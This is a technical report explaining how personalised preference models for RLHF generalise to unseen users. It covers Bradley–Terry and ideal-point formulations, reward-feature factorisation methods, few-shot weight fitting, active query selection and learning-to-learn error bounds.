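# Few-shot generalisation to unseen users in preference models: bounds from learning-to-learn theory

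## Comparisons, reward models and the problem of unseen users

A preference model predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. Companies that build large language models train preference models on human judgements, then tune the language model towards responses that the preference model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual preference model makes the same prediction for everybody, whereas a personalised one makes a separate prediction for each user. Personalisation is difficult in practice because most of the people the model will serve took no part in its training, and few of them will answer more than a handful of questions. Few-shot generalisation to unseen users means predicting a new user's preferences well from those few answers.

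A common design uses data from many users to learn a shared representation, which is a function that turns a prompt and response into a short list of numbers. It then fits only a small set of personal weights on those numbers for each new user. Learning-to-learn theory addresses whether a representation learned from some users will work for others. It studies learners that train on several tasks in order to do well on new tasks from the same source, and here each user counts as one task. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, proved general error bounds for such learners and mentioned users' preferences for products as one application. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, adapted the proof to a preference model for language and images.

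### From comparisons to rewards

The raw material is the comparison: one user sees a prompt and two responses, and answers which of the two they prefer. An answer gives an order and no amounts. The amounts come from a reward function $r$, which assigns a number to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with higher numbers for better responses. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability of an answer:

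$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and in a personalised model the constant can differ for each user. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on personalised preference learning, concludes that rewards have to be comparable within a user but not across users. If a response has a reward of 4 for one user and 2 for another, we can't tell from those numbers which user likes it more.

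The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify the shape of $r$. Around 1950, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal point model, which places people and items in the same space. Each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item lies closer to it. Tversky's memoir of Coombs, *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992), illustrates the model with voters and candidates on a left–right line. A voter at the far left ranks the candidates from left to right, a voter at the far right ranks them in reverse, and a voter near the middle puts the centrists first. No voter can rank both extremes above the centre, because no point on the line is closer to both ends than to the middle. The shared space therefore rules out some rankings, even though people's preferences can differ widely.

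Tversky also contrasts money, where everyone prefers more, with temperature, where people prefer some middle level and disagree about which. Response length is plausibly like temperature. A reward that is a fixed multiple of length can only represent a preference for longer or shorter responses, whereas an ideal-point model can represent a user who prefers two paragraphs.

In formulas, let $v$ and $v'$ be the embeddings of two responses (lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the text) and let $a$ be the user's ideal point. Then

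$$\Pr(y \succ y') = h\big(\|v'-a\|^2-\|v-a\|^2\big),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1 and $h(t)=1-h(-t)$. With $h=\sigma$ this is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is minus the squared distance, as Chen and colleagues point out. Expanding the squares turns the argument of $h$ into $\|v'\|^2-\|v\|^2+2a\cdot(v-v')$. The user's own quantity $a$ enters only linearly, and the rest is common to all users. This is why one theory can cover both models.

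Ordinary distance may be the wrong measure, since people may care about some differences between items and ignore others. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) instead learns from the data a distance that all users share. If 100 numbers describe each item, this distance has 5,050 unknown entries and each person's ideal point has another 100. By the paper's count, one person alone would have to supply at least 5,150 measurements to determine both, while a thousand people who share the distance would need to supply about 105 each. This count assumes exact measurements of differences in distance, but a human rater's comparison gives only one noisy bit. For such comparisons the paper proves error bounds instead, and sharing the distance still reduces the data needed from each person.

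### Why one reward for everybody fails

Suppose that 51% of users prefer the first of two responses and 49% prefer the second. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* to show what happens when a system cannot tell users apart. If it always gives the first response, 49% of users are unhappy every time. If it gives each response in proportion to how many users prefer it, every user is unhappy about half the time.

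They restate the problem as a game. Let $z$ be the chance that a randomly drawn user prefers the first response; it varies from user to user, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users. A player who has to choose a response before learning who the user is should follow the average, and wins with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}z,\,1-\mathbb{E}z)$. A player who learns the user's identity first can follow that user's own $z$. The second player does at least as well:

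$$\mathbb{E}\max(z,\,1-z)\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}z,\,1-\mathbb{E}z).$$

A player who knows the user can do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always ignore the extra information. The size of the gain depends on how preferences vary between users. If 51% of users always pick the first response and 49% always pick the second, knowing the user raises the chance of winning from 0.51 to 1. If every user is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 51% of the time, the chance stays at 0.51. Pooled comparisons look the same in the two cases, and fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to either would give the same gap of about 0.04 between the responses. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which choices came from the same person, so Barreto and colleagues ask for an anonymous rater label on each comparison.

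Personalisation gains nothing when all users agree. A model that can distinguish users then has more to estimate, and Barreto and colleagues show that their error bound generally gets worse. Some existing datasets show almost this much agreement. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of judgements on generated images, Chen and colleagues count only 701 disagreements among 12,487 image pairs that different users labelled. They attribute this to the written rubric, which raters had to follow instead of their own criteria. That seems right, and it means that high agreement in such data is weak evidence that people would agree without a rubric.

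General-purpose reward models predict people's preferences poorly when tastes differ. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. A larger model was not necessarily better, as a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model of the same family on all three scores.

### Seen and unseen users

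A company that has trained a personalised model on comparisons from 1,000 people might want to predict those people's preferences on response pairs they have not judged. These people are seen users, and the model already holds personal weights for each of them. The company might also want predictions for an unseen user, whose comparisons were not used in training and for whom the model has no weights. Barreto and colleagues call these two abilities intra-user and inter-user generalisation, respectively.

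For an unseen user, the company can start from the average of the seen users' weights, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This is zero-shot prediction, and it treats all new users alike. In few-shot adaptation, the company instead obtains some comparisons from the new user and fits their personal weights while keeping the representation fixed. A fair test then scores the model on other comparisons from the same user, as *PerSPL* does.

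Researchers simulate new users by holding some users out of training. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits the users of two datasets, PRISM and Reddit TLDR, into equal seen and unseen halves. PRISM retains 1,287 users with about six conversations each after filtering. Reddit TLDR retains 40 annotators with about 3,750 labelled pairs each, so the representation for that dataset is learned from 20 people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports separate scores for seen and unseen users as well as their average. The separate scores are useful because strong results on seen users can hide weak results on unseen users in the average.

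Predicting new pairs for seen users requires only the mild assumption that each user's future comparisons come from the same source as their past ones. The corresponding bound of Maurer and colleagues holds for any collection of tasks, however they were chosen. That assumption is not enough for unseen users. Suppose all 1,000 training users care only about length and formality. Nothing in their comparisons would then lead the model to learn a component for humour. Its predictions for a new user who cares only about humour will be no better than guesses, however many comparisons that user answers, and no one could have foreseen this from the training data.

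The new users must therefore be linked to the old ones in some way. The theory assumes that both are drawn independently from one population. If one newcomer in ten cares only about humour, then about 100 of the 1,000 training users did too, and the representation could have learned that preference. If the figure is one in 10,000, the training set probably contains no such user, but such newcomers are also too rare to change the average error much. The assumption thus supports claims about the average error across newcomers. Whether it holds depends on how the training users were recruited. A company that trains on paid contractors in one country and serves the public in fifty has drawn the two groups from different populations.

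### The vocabulary of error bounds

Suppose a new user, Ana, has answered 20 comparisons. For each one, the model computes a reward gap $t$, the reward of the response Ana chose minus the reward of the other, so $t$ is positive when the model predicts her choice correctly.

A *loss* measures how bad a prediction is. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The Bradley–Terry model uses the log loss, $-\log\sigma(t)$, which is 0.13 at $t=2$ and 2.13 at $t=-2$. The log loss has no upper limit, but the theorems require losses between 0 and 1, so Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale it.

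A loss is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most $L$ times that amount. The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz, because moving $t$ from $-0.001$ to $0.001$ drops the loss from 1 to 0. Maurer and colleagues' worked example uses the truncated hinge loss, which is 1 for $t\le 0$, falls linearly to 0 at $t=1$ and stays there. Moving $t$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers this loss from 0.7 to 0.6, so $L=1$. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so any upper bound on it also limits the rate of wrong predictions. The Lipschitz property matters for transfer because it ensures that a small error in the representation can increase the loss only slightly.

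*Training error* is the average loss on the comparisons used to fit the model. If the fitted model gets 3 of Ana's 20 comparisons wrong, its training error in 0–1 loss is 0.15. *Risk* is the expected loss on a new comparison from the same source, which might be 0.25 for Ana. For unseen users in general, risk is also an average over people. It is the expected loss when we draw a user from the population, collect their comparisons, fit the weights, and test on a new comparison from that user.

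*Excess risk* is the risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the chosen class could reach with full knowledge of the source. If the best possible representation and weights would still get 20% of Ana's comparisons wrong, a model with risk 0.25 has an excess risk of 0.05. But if her taste depends on something that no model in the class can express, the best achievable risk might be 0.45. A model with risk 0.46 would then have an excess risk of only 0.01 and be nearly useless to her. The bounds apply to excess risk. Maurer and colleagues describe it as a "hope" that the best achievable risk is small, and their theorems hold even if it is large.

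The phrase *with probability at least $1-\delta$* allows for training data that are unrepresentative by chance, such as 1,000 recruits who all happen to like short answers. If $\delta=0.05$ and 100 teams each recruit their own training users from the same population, the bound will hold for at least 95 of the teams on average. This does not mean that the model works for 95% of new users. The bounds grow slowly as $\delta$ shrinks because they depend on its logarithm. In the main learning-to-learn bound of Maurer and colleagues, going from $\delta=0.05$ to $\delta=0.001$ raises the term containing $\delta$ by less than 40%.

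The *complexity* of a class of functions measures how well its members can fit pure noise. If Ana's 20 answers are replaced with coin flips, a single fixed function will match about 10 of them, but a class with a function for every one of the million or so possible answer patterns will always contain one that matches all 20. A low training error within that class is therefore no evidence that the function will predict Ana's other answers. Maurer and colleagues measure complexity with the Gaussian average, which uses random numbers from a bell curve in place of coin flips. Barreto and colleagues instead use the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within $\alpha$ in loss of one of them. If a class has a single weight between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by no more than the weight does, five functions suffice for $\alpha=0.1$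 and fifty for $\alpha=0.01$.

### Notation

The papers use the same letters for different things, so this report uses one set of symbols for all of them. $N$ is the number of training users, $m$ the number of comparisons from each, and $m'$ the number from a new user. $K$ is the number of personal weights and $D$ the dimension of the input embedding.

| Quantity | Symbol | Maurer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Barreto and colleagues |
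|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training users | $N$ | $T$ | $N$ | $m$ |
| Comparisons per training user | $m$ | $n$ | $m$ | $n$ |
| Comparisons from a new user | $m'$ | $n$ | $m$ | $\hat n$ |
| Personal weights | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ | $d$ |
| Embedding dimension | $D$ | $d$ | $D$ | no symbol |
| Shared representation | $\varphi$ | $h$ | $f$ and the prototypes | $\phi_\theta$ |
| One user's weights | $w$ | $f$ | $w^{(i)}$ | $\mathbf{w}_h$ |
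| Population of users | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | $\mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{H}}$ |

Chen and colleagues describe each user as a weighted average of $K$ prototypes, which are typical preference profiles. Their ideal-point "reward" is a distance, so smaller values are better. Canal and colleagues use $K$ for the number of users and $d$ for the embedding dimension.

Two of the columns use a single letter for both $m$ and $m'$, because the theorems of Maurer and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues assume that a new user answers exactly as many comparisons as each training user did. Barreto and colleagues treat the two numbers separately and expect $m'$, the new user's number, to be much smaller than $m$, which is closer to how such a model would be used in practice.

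## Fitting a new user while the representation stays fixed

A few comparisons from a new user are enough to estimate only a few parameters, so a personalised preference model must do most of its learning before that user arrives. Training fits the representation and all training users' weights jointly on their pooled comparisons. Adaptation then holds the representation fixed and fits only the new user's weights.

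Barreto and colleagues call the simplest version a reward-feature model. The representation $\varphi(x,y)$ turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into $K$ numbers, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x,y)=\langle \varphi(x,y),\,w\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\varphi_k(x,y).$$

Suppose $\varphi_1$ measures how warm a response is. If Ana's first weight is 2, each extra point of warmth raises her reward by 2. Her weight would be negative if she disliked warm responses. Training extracts the components from the comparisons, so nobody has to define warmth in advance or ask Ana about it. In practice, a component rarely matches a single clear trait like warmth. Barreto and colleagues build $\varphi$ from the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B by replacing its final layer with $K$ outputs.

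Two other groups proposed the same architecture at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from collaborative ranking, which represents rewards as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. If tastes have only $K$ underlying components, this table is the product of two smaller ones, with $K$ weights for each user and $K$ features for each item, and a small share of the possible comparisons can be enough to reconstruct it. With language models, the items are all possible pairs of prompt and response, far too many for a table, so a function has to compute their features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called PReF, concentrates on how to carry out the two stages.

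### Training on everyone's comparisons

For comparison $j$ by user $i$, let $\delta_{ij}$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Training minimises the total log loss over the representation and all users' weights at once:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w_1,\dots,w_N}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\sigma\big(\langle w_i,\delta_{ij}\rangle\big),\qquad \delta_{ij}=\varphi(x_{ij},y^{+}_{ij})-\varphi(x_{ij},y^{-}_{ij}).$$

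Barreto and colleagues print this loss without $\sigma$. That must be a mistake, since the inner product is negative whenever the model predicts the wrong answer, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Bose and colleagues also divide each user's sum by that user's number of comparisons, so that users with many comparisons don't dominate the representation.

User labels are essential when training the representation. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model, which ignores who gave each answer, and then refitted its last layer to each new user. This did about as well as no adaptation. The reason is probably that a quality half of the users like and half dislike cancels out in the average reward, so ordinary training does little to preserve it and leaves the new user's weights with no useful features to act on.

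Joint training is difficult because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. Take $K=1$. Positive weights on warmth and negative weights on coldness give identical predictions. Halfway between these two solutions both the weights and the feature are zero, and the model predicts 50% for every comparison. The loss therefore has separate low points with higher ground between them, and gradient descent can get stuck in a poor one. More components bring more ambiguity. For any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $R$,

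$$w^{\top}\varphi=(w^{\top}R^{-1})(R\varphi),$$

so the comparisons can't show whether the "true" components are warmth and brevity or two mixtures of them. This does no harm to predictions in itself, since a new user's weights adjust to whichever version training has produced. But it lets the weights or the features grow very large, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to hurt performance.

The first remedy is a penalty on large user weights. The second is a better starting point, found by using singular value decomposition to approximate the table of recorded answers (users by response pairs) as a product of two thinner tables. Without this starting point, results varied much more between training runs, particularly for new users.

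The second remedy works only if several users judge the same response pairs. PRISM's users each held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate the users and generate 50 answers for each pair. Most of their evidence therefore comes from simulated users.

### Adaptation as logistic regression

Once $\varphi$ is fixed, each of Ana's $m'$ comparisons is just a list of $K$ known numbers, $\delta_j$. Her weights solve

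$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m'}\log\big(1+e^{-\langle w,\delta_j\rangle}\big),$$

where each term is the same log loss as before, because $-\log\sigma(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It lacks the usual constant term, since swapping the two responses has to swap their probabilities.

The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of $w$. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a global minimum, and gradient descent with suitable steps approaches the lowest loss from any starting point. Convexity matters for the theory as well as for speed, because the theorems of Maurer and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues concern weights that minimise the new user's loss, and are useful in practice only if a computer can find those weights.

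Convexity doesn't guarantee that the data determine the weights. Suppose some $w$ predicts all five of Ana's answers correctly. Then $2w$ predicts them with more confidence and has a lower loss, $4w$ has a lower loss still, and no finite $w$ is best. This nearly always happens when there are no more comparisons than weights. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent it by adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, which makes large weights costly. (Their paper prints this term with the wrong sign.)

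Freezing the representation also limits overfitting when a new user has given only a few answers. When Barreto and colleagues tested a variant that trains a small neural network along with the user weights, it performed poorly with ten comparisons per new user, probably because it had too many parameters for so little data.

### Users as mixtures of prototypes

Bose et al. and Chen et al. limit the size of the weights in another way, by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. Each user is then a mixture of $K$ typical users. An unrestricted model can use a single length component for everyone, with a positive weight for users who prefer long responses and a negative weight for those who prefer short ones. A mixture model can't use negative weights, so it needs one component that rewards length and another that rewards brevity. With $K=1$, a mixture model gives every user the same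 reward.

LoRe computes its components as linear functions of a 4,096-number embedding from an existing reward model, which stays frozen. The trainable parameters are $4{,}096K$ shared numbers and $K$ weights per training user.

PAL, the framework of Chen and colleagues, comes in two versions. In PAL-A the prototypes are ideal points $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and a user's own ideal point is their weighted average. A learned function $f$ maps responses (with their prompts) and ideal points into a space where distance represents dissimilarity. With the sign chosen so that higher is better,

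$$r(x,y)=-\big\|f(x,y)-f(a)\big\|^2,\qquad a=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_k .$$

If one prototype prefers responses of 50 words and the other 300, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 describe a user who prefers 100. No weights can describe a new user who wants 600 words, because the maximum is 300, and further comparisons from that person won't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for users outside the region that the prototypes span.

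When $f$ is linear, the reward gap is linear in the user's weights, as it is in the ideal point in the basic model, so fitting them with the log loss is logistic regression with a known offset. However, Chen and colleagues use a two-layer neural network for $f$ in their experiments on real datasets. The mapped ideal point $f(a)$ is then no longer linear in the weights, and the problem may not be convex.

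In PAL-B a user's ideal depends on the prompt, so the same person can want brevity in a factual answer and expansiveness in a story. Prototype $k$ is a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward measures how well the response matches the user's weighted average of these directions. Again with higher values better,

$$r(x,y)=\Big\langle f(y),\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k(x)\Big\rangle=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\big\langle f(y),g_k(x)\big\rangle .$$

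The right-hand side is a reward-feature model with $\varphi_k(x,y)=\langle f(y),g_k(x)\rangle$, as Bose and colleagues point out. Fitting a new user in PAL-B is therefore a convex problem if the loss is convex, even when $f$ and $g_k$ are neural networks. Training initialises both versions randomly, draws batches of comparisons from a mixture of users, and updates the shared functions and the users' weights together. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more engineering to match it.

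### What three answers can settle

Take $K=2$, with warmth and brevity as the components, and let Ana's weights be $w$ and $1-w$. Assume for now that she always chooses the response with the higher reward. Before she answers anything, $w$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She then answers three questions:

| First response minus second (warmth, brevity) | Ana's choice | Implication | Range left for $w$ |
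|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | First | $w-(1-w)>0$ | 0.5 to 1 |
| (1, −3) | Second | $w-3(1-w)<0$ | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| (1, −2) | First | $w-2(1-w)>0$ | 0.667 to 0.75 |

Three answers have cut the range to a twelfth of its original width. When one response is a point warmer, the model can now predict Ana's choice unless the other is between 2 and 3 points briefer. A question in which the first response was both warmer and briefer would not have narrowed the range, because Ana would prefer that response under every possible $w$.

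*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning with many more weights. Each answer rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane, and the method keeps the region that remains after every answer. It treats answers as free of noise, even though people sometimes contradict themselves. If no weights fit all the answers, it uses the best-fitting estimate.

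This analysis relies heavily on the assumption that answers are noiseless. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a true $w$ of 0.7, Ana would give the three answers in the table with probabilities of 60%, 55% and 52%. She would give all three only 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% for someone flipping a coin. Logistic regression on these answers puts $w$ at about 0.76, slightly outside the noiseless range, because it allows that her second answer may have been a mistake. If all the feature differences were ten times as large, she would give this set of answers 63% of the time. The information in a comparison therefore depends on how decisively the person answers, and the questions that would narrow the range most are often close calls.

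The three answers also narrow the range of $w$ only because the feature differences are known. If the representation were unknown and Ana were the only user, her answers would not rule out any value of $w$. A representation that makes the first response better on both components in the first and third questions, and worse on both in the second, reproduces all her answers whatever the value of $w$. Even a linear representation with two components has 8,192 unknown numbers for a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

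Other users' comparisons supply the data needed to learn the representation. In one experiment, Bose and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated users with 45 comparisons each, or 45,000 in all. With two components whose weights sum to one, each user adds only one unknown weight, so nearly all the comparisons are available to determine the representation. Once it is fixed, Ana's three answers only have to determine $w$. But any error in the representation carries over into her result. If the brevity difference in the third question were −1.5 instead of −2, the correct lower limit for $w$ would be 0.6.

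### Choosing the questions

If Ana's answers are noiseless, the best next question splits the remaining range of $w$ in half. It asks her to choose between a response that is one point warmer and one that is about 2.4 points briefer. Ten halving questions would narrow $w$ from the full range to about a thousandth of it. Randomly chosen questions are less efficient because many have predictable answers.

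Shenfeld and colleagues extend this idea to noisy answers and any number of weights. They keep a matrix that records how much the user's answers so far have revealed in each direction:

$$H=\beta I+\sum_{j}\sigma'\big(\langle\hat w,\delta_j\rangle\big)\,\delta_j\delta_j^{\top}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the current estimate and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$, which is greatest when the predicted preference probability is one half. The next query is the response pair whose feature difference $\delta$ has the largest value of $\sqrt{\delta^{\top}H^{-1}\delta}$. Up to a constant factor, this value measures how far the predicted reward gap could be from the true one.

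Suppose a user has answered four questions that differed only in warmth, by 2 points each, and chose the warmer response twice. The estimated weights are zero, the slope is 0.25, and with $\beta=1$ the matrix $H$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new pair that differs by one point of warmth scores 0.45, and one that differs by one point of brevity scores 1, so the next question should be about brevity. In the paper's test, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

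Pădurean and colleagues have the narrower goal of finding the best response to a single prompt in a pool of 20 or 40 candidates. They compare the current favourite with the candidate that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights still possible, and stop once that margin is small. Their method can finish while the weights are still quite uncertain, as long as the same response wins under all the weights still possible.

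The learning-to-learn theorems assume that a new user's comparisons are drawn independently at random from the same source as the comparisons used to test the model. This assumption fails when questions are chosen actively. A company that chooses its questions well may need fewer answers than the theorems suggest, but it can't cite the theorems as a guarantee.

### Inferring the weights without a full refit

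Logistic regression fits each new user's weights from scratch, without using the weights of earlier users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* argues that estimates from so few comparisons are inaccurate, and that a single set of weights doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. It proposes instead an encoder, a network that computes the weights directly from the comparisons.

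The encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian in a shared preference space. The mean represents the taste that the comparison suggests, and the variance represents the uncertainty. Multiplying these Gaussians gives one Gaussian for the user, in which more certain comparisons count for more. In one dimension, comparisons with means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.25 combine into a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. Each of the $K$ components also has a Gaussian in this space, and components whose Gaussians are closer to the user's get larger weights. The weights again sum to one. The calculation takes a single pass through the network.

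The combined variance depends only on the separate variances, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions give as narrow a curve as two that agree. Contradictory answers show up only indirectly. The user's mean falls between the components, the weights become more even, and the training loss makes predictions less extreme where the weighted components disagree.

More seriously, an encoder applies a fixed rule, so extra answers need not bring the weights closer to the best ones for that user. Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both report that variational preference learning, an earlier encoder method, improved little as users gave more answers. The newer design may do better, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights converge to the best ones.

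Meta Reward Modeling, the method of *One Adapts to Any*, keeps gradient descent but learns where to start it. Training imitates the adaptation of a newcomer. The algorithm sets aside 10% of a training user's comparisons and takes one step from the shared starting weights $w_0$ to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ on them:

$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(w_0).$$

It then measures the loss of $w_i$ on the other 90% and changes both $w_0$ and the representation to lower that loss. It later fits a new user the same way, taking one or a few steps from $w_0$.

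A new user's weights stay close to the shared starting point because they are fitted in a few short steps, which has an effect similar to penalising departures from typical weights. The steps may be very short, since the paper gives a learning rate of 0.001 for PRISM and uses the Adam optimiser. If Adam starts afresh for each user, its first step changes each weight by about 0.001. Users' predictions could then differ appreciably only if the components took large values.

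The method also gives more weight to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly after adaptation. With the paper's settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. In the paper's tests, this weighting slightly raised both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served users. The learning-to-learn bounds, however, apply to training that weights all users equally.

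Neither the encoder nor the single step returns the weights that minimise the new user's loss, so theorems about minimisers don't directly apply. Barreto and colleagues suggest treating the fitting procedure as part of the model, which leaves only the shared parameters to learn, and applying a general error bound to the result. They describe this for logistic regression, but the argument doesn't seem to depend on which procedure fits the weights, so it should carry over to the encoder and the single step.

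### How many personal weights

The number of weights, $K$, sets how finely the model can distinguish users. If $K$ is too small, some users with different tastes must share the same weights, however much data they provide. If $K$ is too large, the users stop sharing components. With $K=N$, training could make each component one user's own reward function and give that user a weight of 1 on it. This would fit the training users as well as $N$ separate models do, but it would have the same weakness, because a new user would have to be described as a mixture of $N$ other users from only a few answers. Barreto and colleagues warn of this outcome and recommend limiting $K$ or penalising complexity. Separate models need a lot of data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reward model on one user's answers alone, it took more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

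The best $K$ found in practice varies widely. With 40 answers from each new user on their version of PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little improvement beyond six components. The singular values of the table of training answers, which measure how much each further component explains, level off at about the same number, so they may offer a quick way to choose $K$. *One Adapts to Any* uses only two components and reports no noticeable gain from more. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who independently like or dislike each of 13 features, and needed at least 32 learned components before accuracy stopped depending on how much the users disagreed. Real raters with a few conversations each probably reveal far fewer than 13 independent differences.

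Bose and colleagues choose $K$ between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data. A newcomer's weights are fitted to only $m'$ comparisons, usually far fewer than the $m$ available for each training user. Testing on new comparisons from training users will therefore tend to favour a larger $K$ than newcomers' data can support, so a company that wants to serve newcomers should hold out whole users instead.

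## The learning-to-learn theorem of Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes

Holding out whole users measures how well one trained representation serves new users. A theorem can bound the error before training starts, assuming that new users and training users come from the same population. That assumption goes back to Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), which treated the tasks themselves as random draws. Maurer and colleagues built their theorem on it, and *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) still cites both works as foundations of the theory.

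### Users as random draws

Ordinary learning theory concerns a single task and assumes that all examples come independently from one distribution, so low error on many past examples is evidence of low error on future ones. Baxter applied this reasoning to whole tasks. For example, telling the letter A from all other characters is one task, telling B from all others is another, and a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with every such task. A learner that discovers this step on some characters can use it on unseen characters, provided that both come from the same source, which Baxter calls the environment.

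Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, suggest thinking of each task as corresponding to a person, for instance completing the sentences in that person's email. For preferences, the input $X$ is a prompt with two responses, and the label $Y$ records which response the user prefers. A user is then a probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs and labels, and the environment $\eta$ is the population of users. Because $\mu$ covers the prompts a person brings as well as their taste, two people with identical tastes count as different tasks if one asks about cooking and the other about tax law.

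In a reward-feature model, $\varphi(X)$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The function $f_w$ uses the personal weights to turn this difference into a reward gap. In the models above, $f_w$ is a weighted sum, though the theorems also allow other functions.

Baxter scores a representation by the lowest risk that any weights could reach for each user, averaged over the population:

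$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\eta}\Big[\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mu}\,\ell\big(f_w(\varphi(X)),Y\big)\Big].$$

Training can only estimate this score from $N$ users with $m$ comparisons each. For a neural-network representation with $W$ adjustable parameters, Baxter proves that the score is at most $\varepsilon$ above the average training loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N\ge\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[W\log\tfrac1\varepsilon+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big],\qquad m\ge\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[\Big(K+1+\tfrac{W}{N}\Big)\log\tfrac1\varepsilon+\tfrac1N\log\tfrac1\delta\Big],$$

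where $c$ is a constant. The number of users must grow with the size of the representation. The number of comparisons per user depends on the $K$ personal weights plus $W/N$, which is each user's share of the cost of the common parameters. Take 24,576 parameters, as many as LoRe has with six components. With 1,000 users the share is about 25, and with 100,000 users it is about a quarter of one parameter.

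Some users can have bad results even when the average is good. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound the proportion of such users. If the score is at most 0.1, at most one user in five has a best achievable risk of 0.5 or more.

### The risk of serving a new user

Baxter's score assumes that each user gets the best possible weights. A real newcomer gets weights fitted to a few answers, and these may be poor even when the representation is excellent. Maurer and colleagues include this source of error. Their risk averages the loss over four steps: draw a user, draw $m$ comparisons, fit the personal weights, and test on a fresh comparison from the same user. In symbols:

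$$\mathcal{E}_\eta(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{Z}\sim\mu^{m}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mu}\;\ell\big(f_{\hat w(\varphi,\mathbf{Z})}(\varphi(X)),\,Y\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{Z}$ stands for the user's $m$ comparisons and $\hat w(\varphi,\mathbf{Z})$ for the weights with the lowest average loss on them.

The benchmark $\mathcal{E}^*_\eta$ is the lowest value of Baxter's score over all representations in the class, so it is computed with the best representation and the best weights for every user. Suppose the benchmark is 0.20, the best representation reaches 0.24 when its weights are estimated from $m$ comparisons, and the learned representation reaches 0.27. The excess risk is then 0.07. More training users can remove at most 0.03 of it, because the other 0.04 comes from the new user's limited data.

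### The two bounds

Training picks the representation $\hat\varphi$ and the weights $\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_N$ with the lowest average loss on all $Nm$ comparisons. The theorems assume that the computer finds this minimum exactly. They also assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1, and that every $f_w$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$. The Gaussian average measures the complexity of the class of representations:

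$$G=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\,\sup_{\varphi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{ijk}\,\varphi_k(X_{ij}),$$

where the $\gamma_{ijk}$ are independent standard normal numbers.

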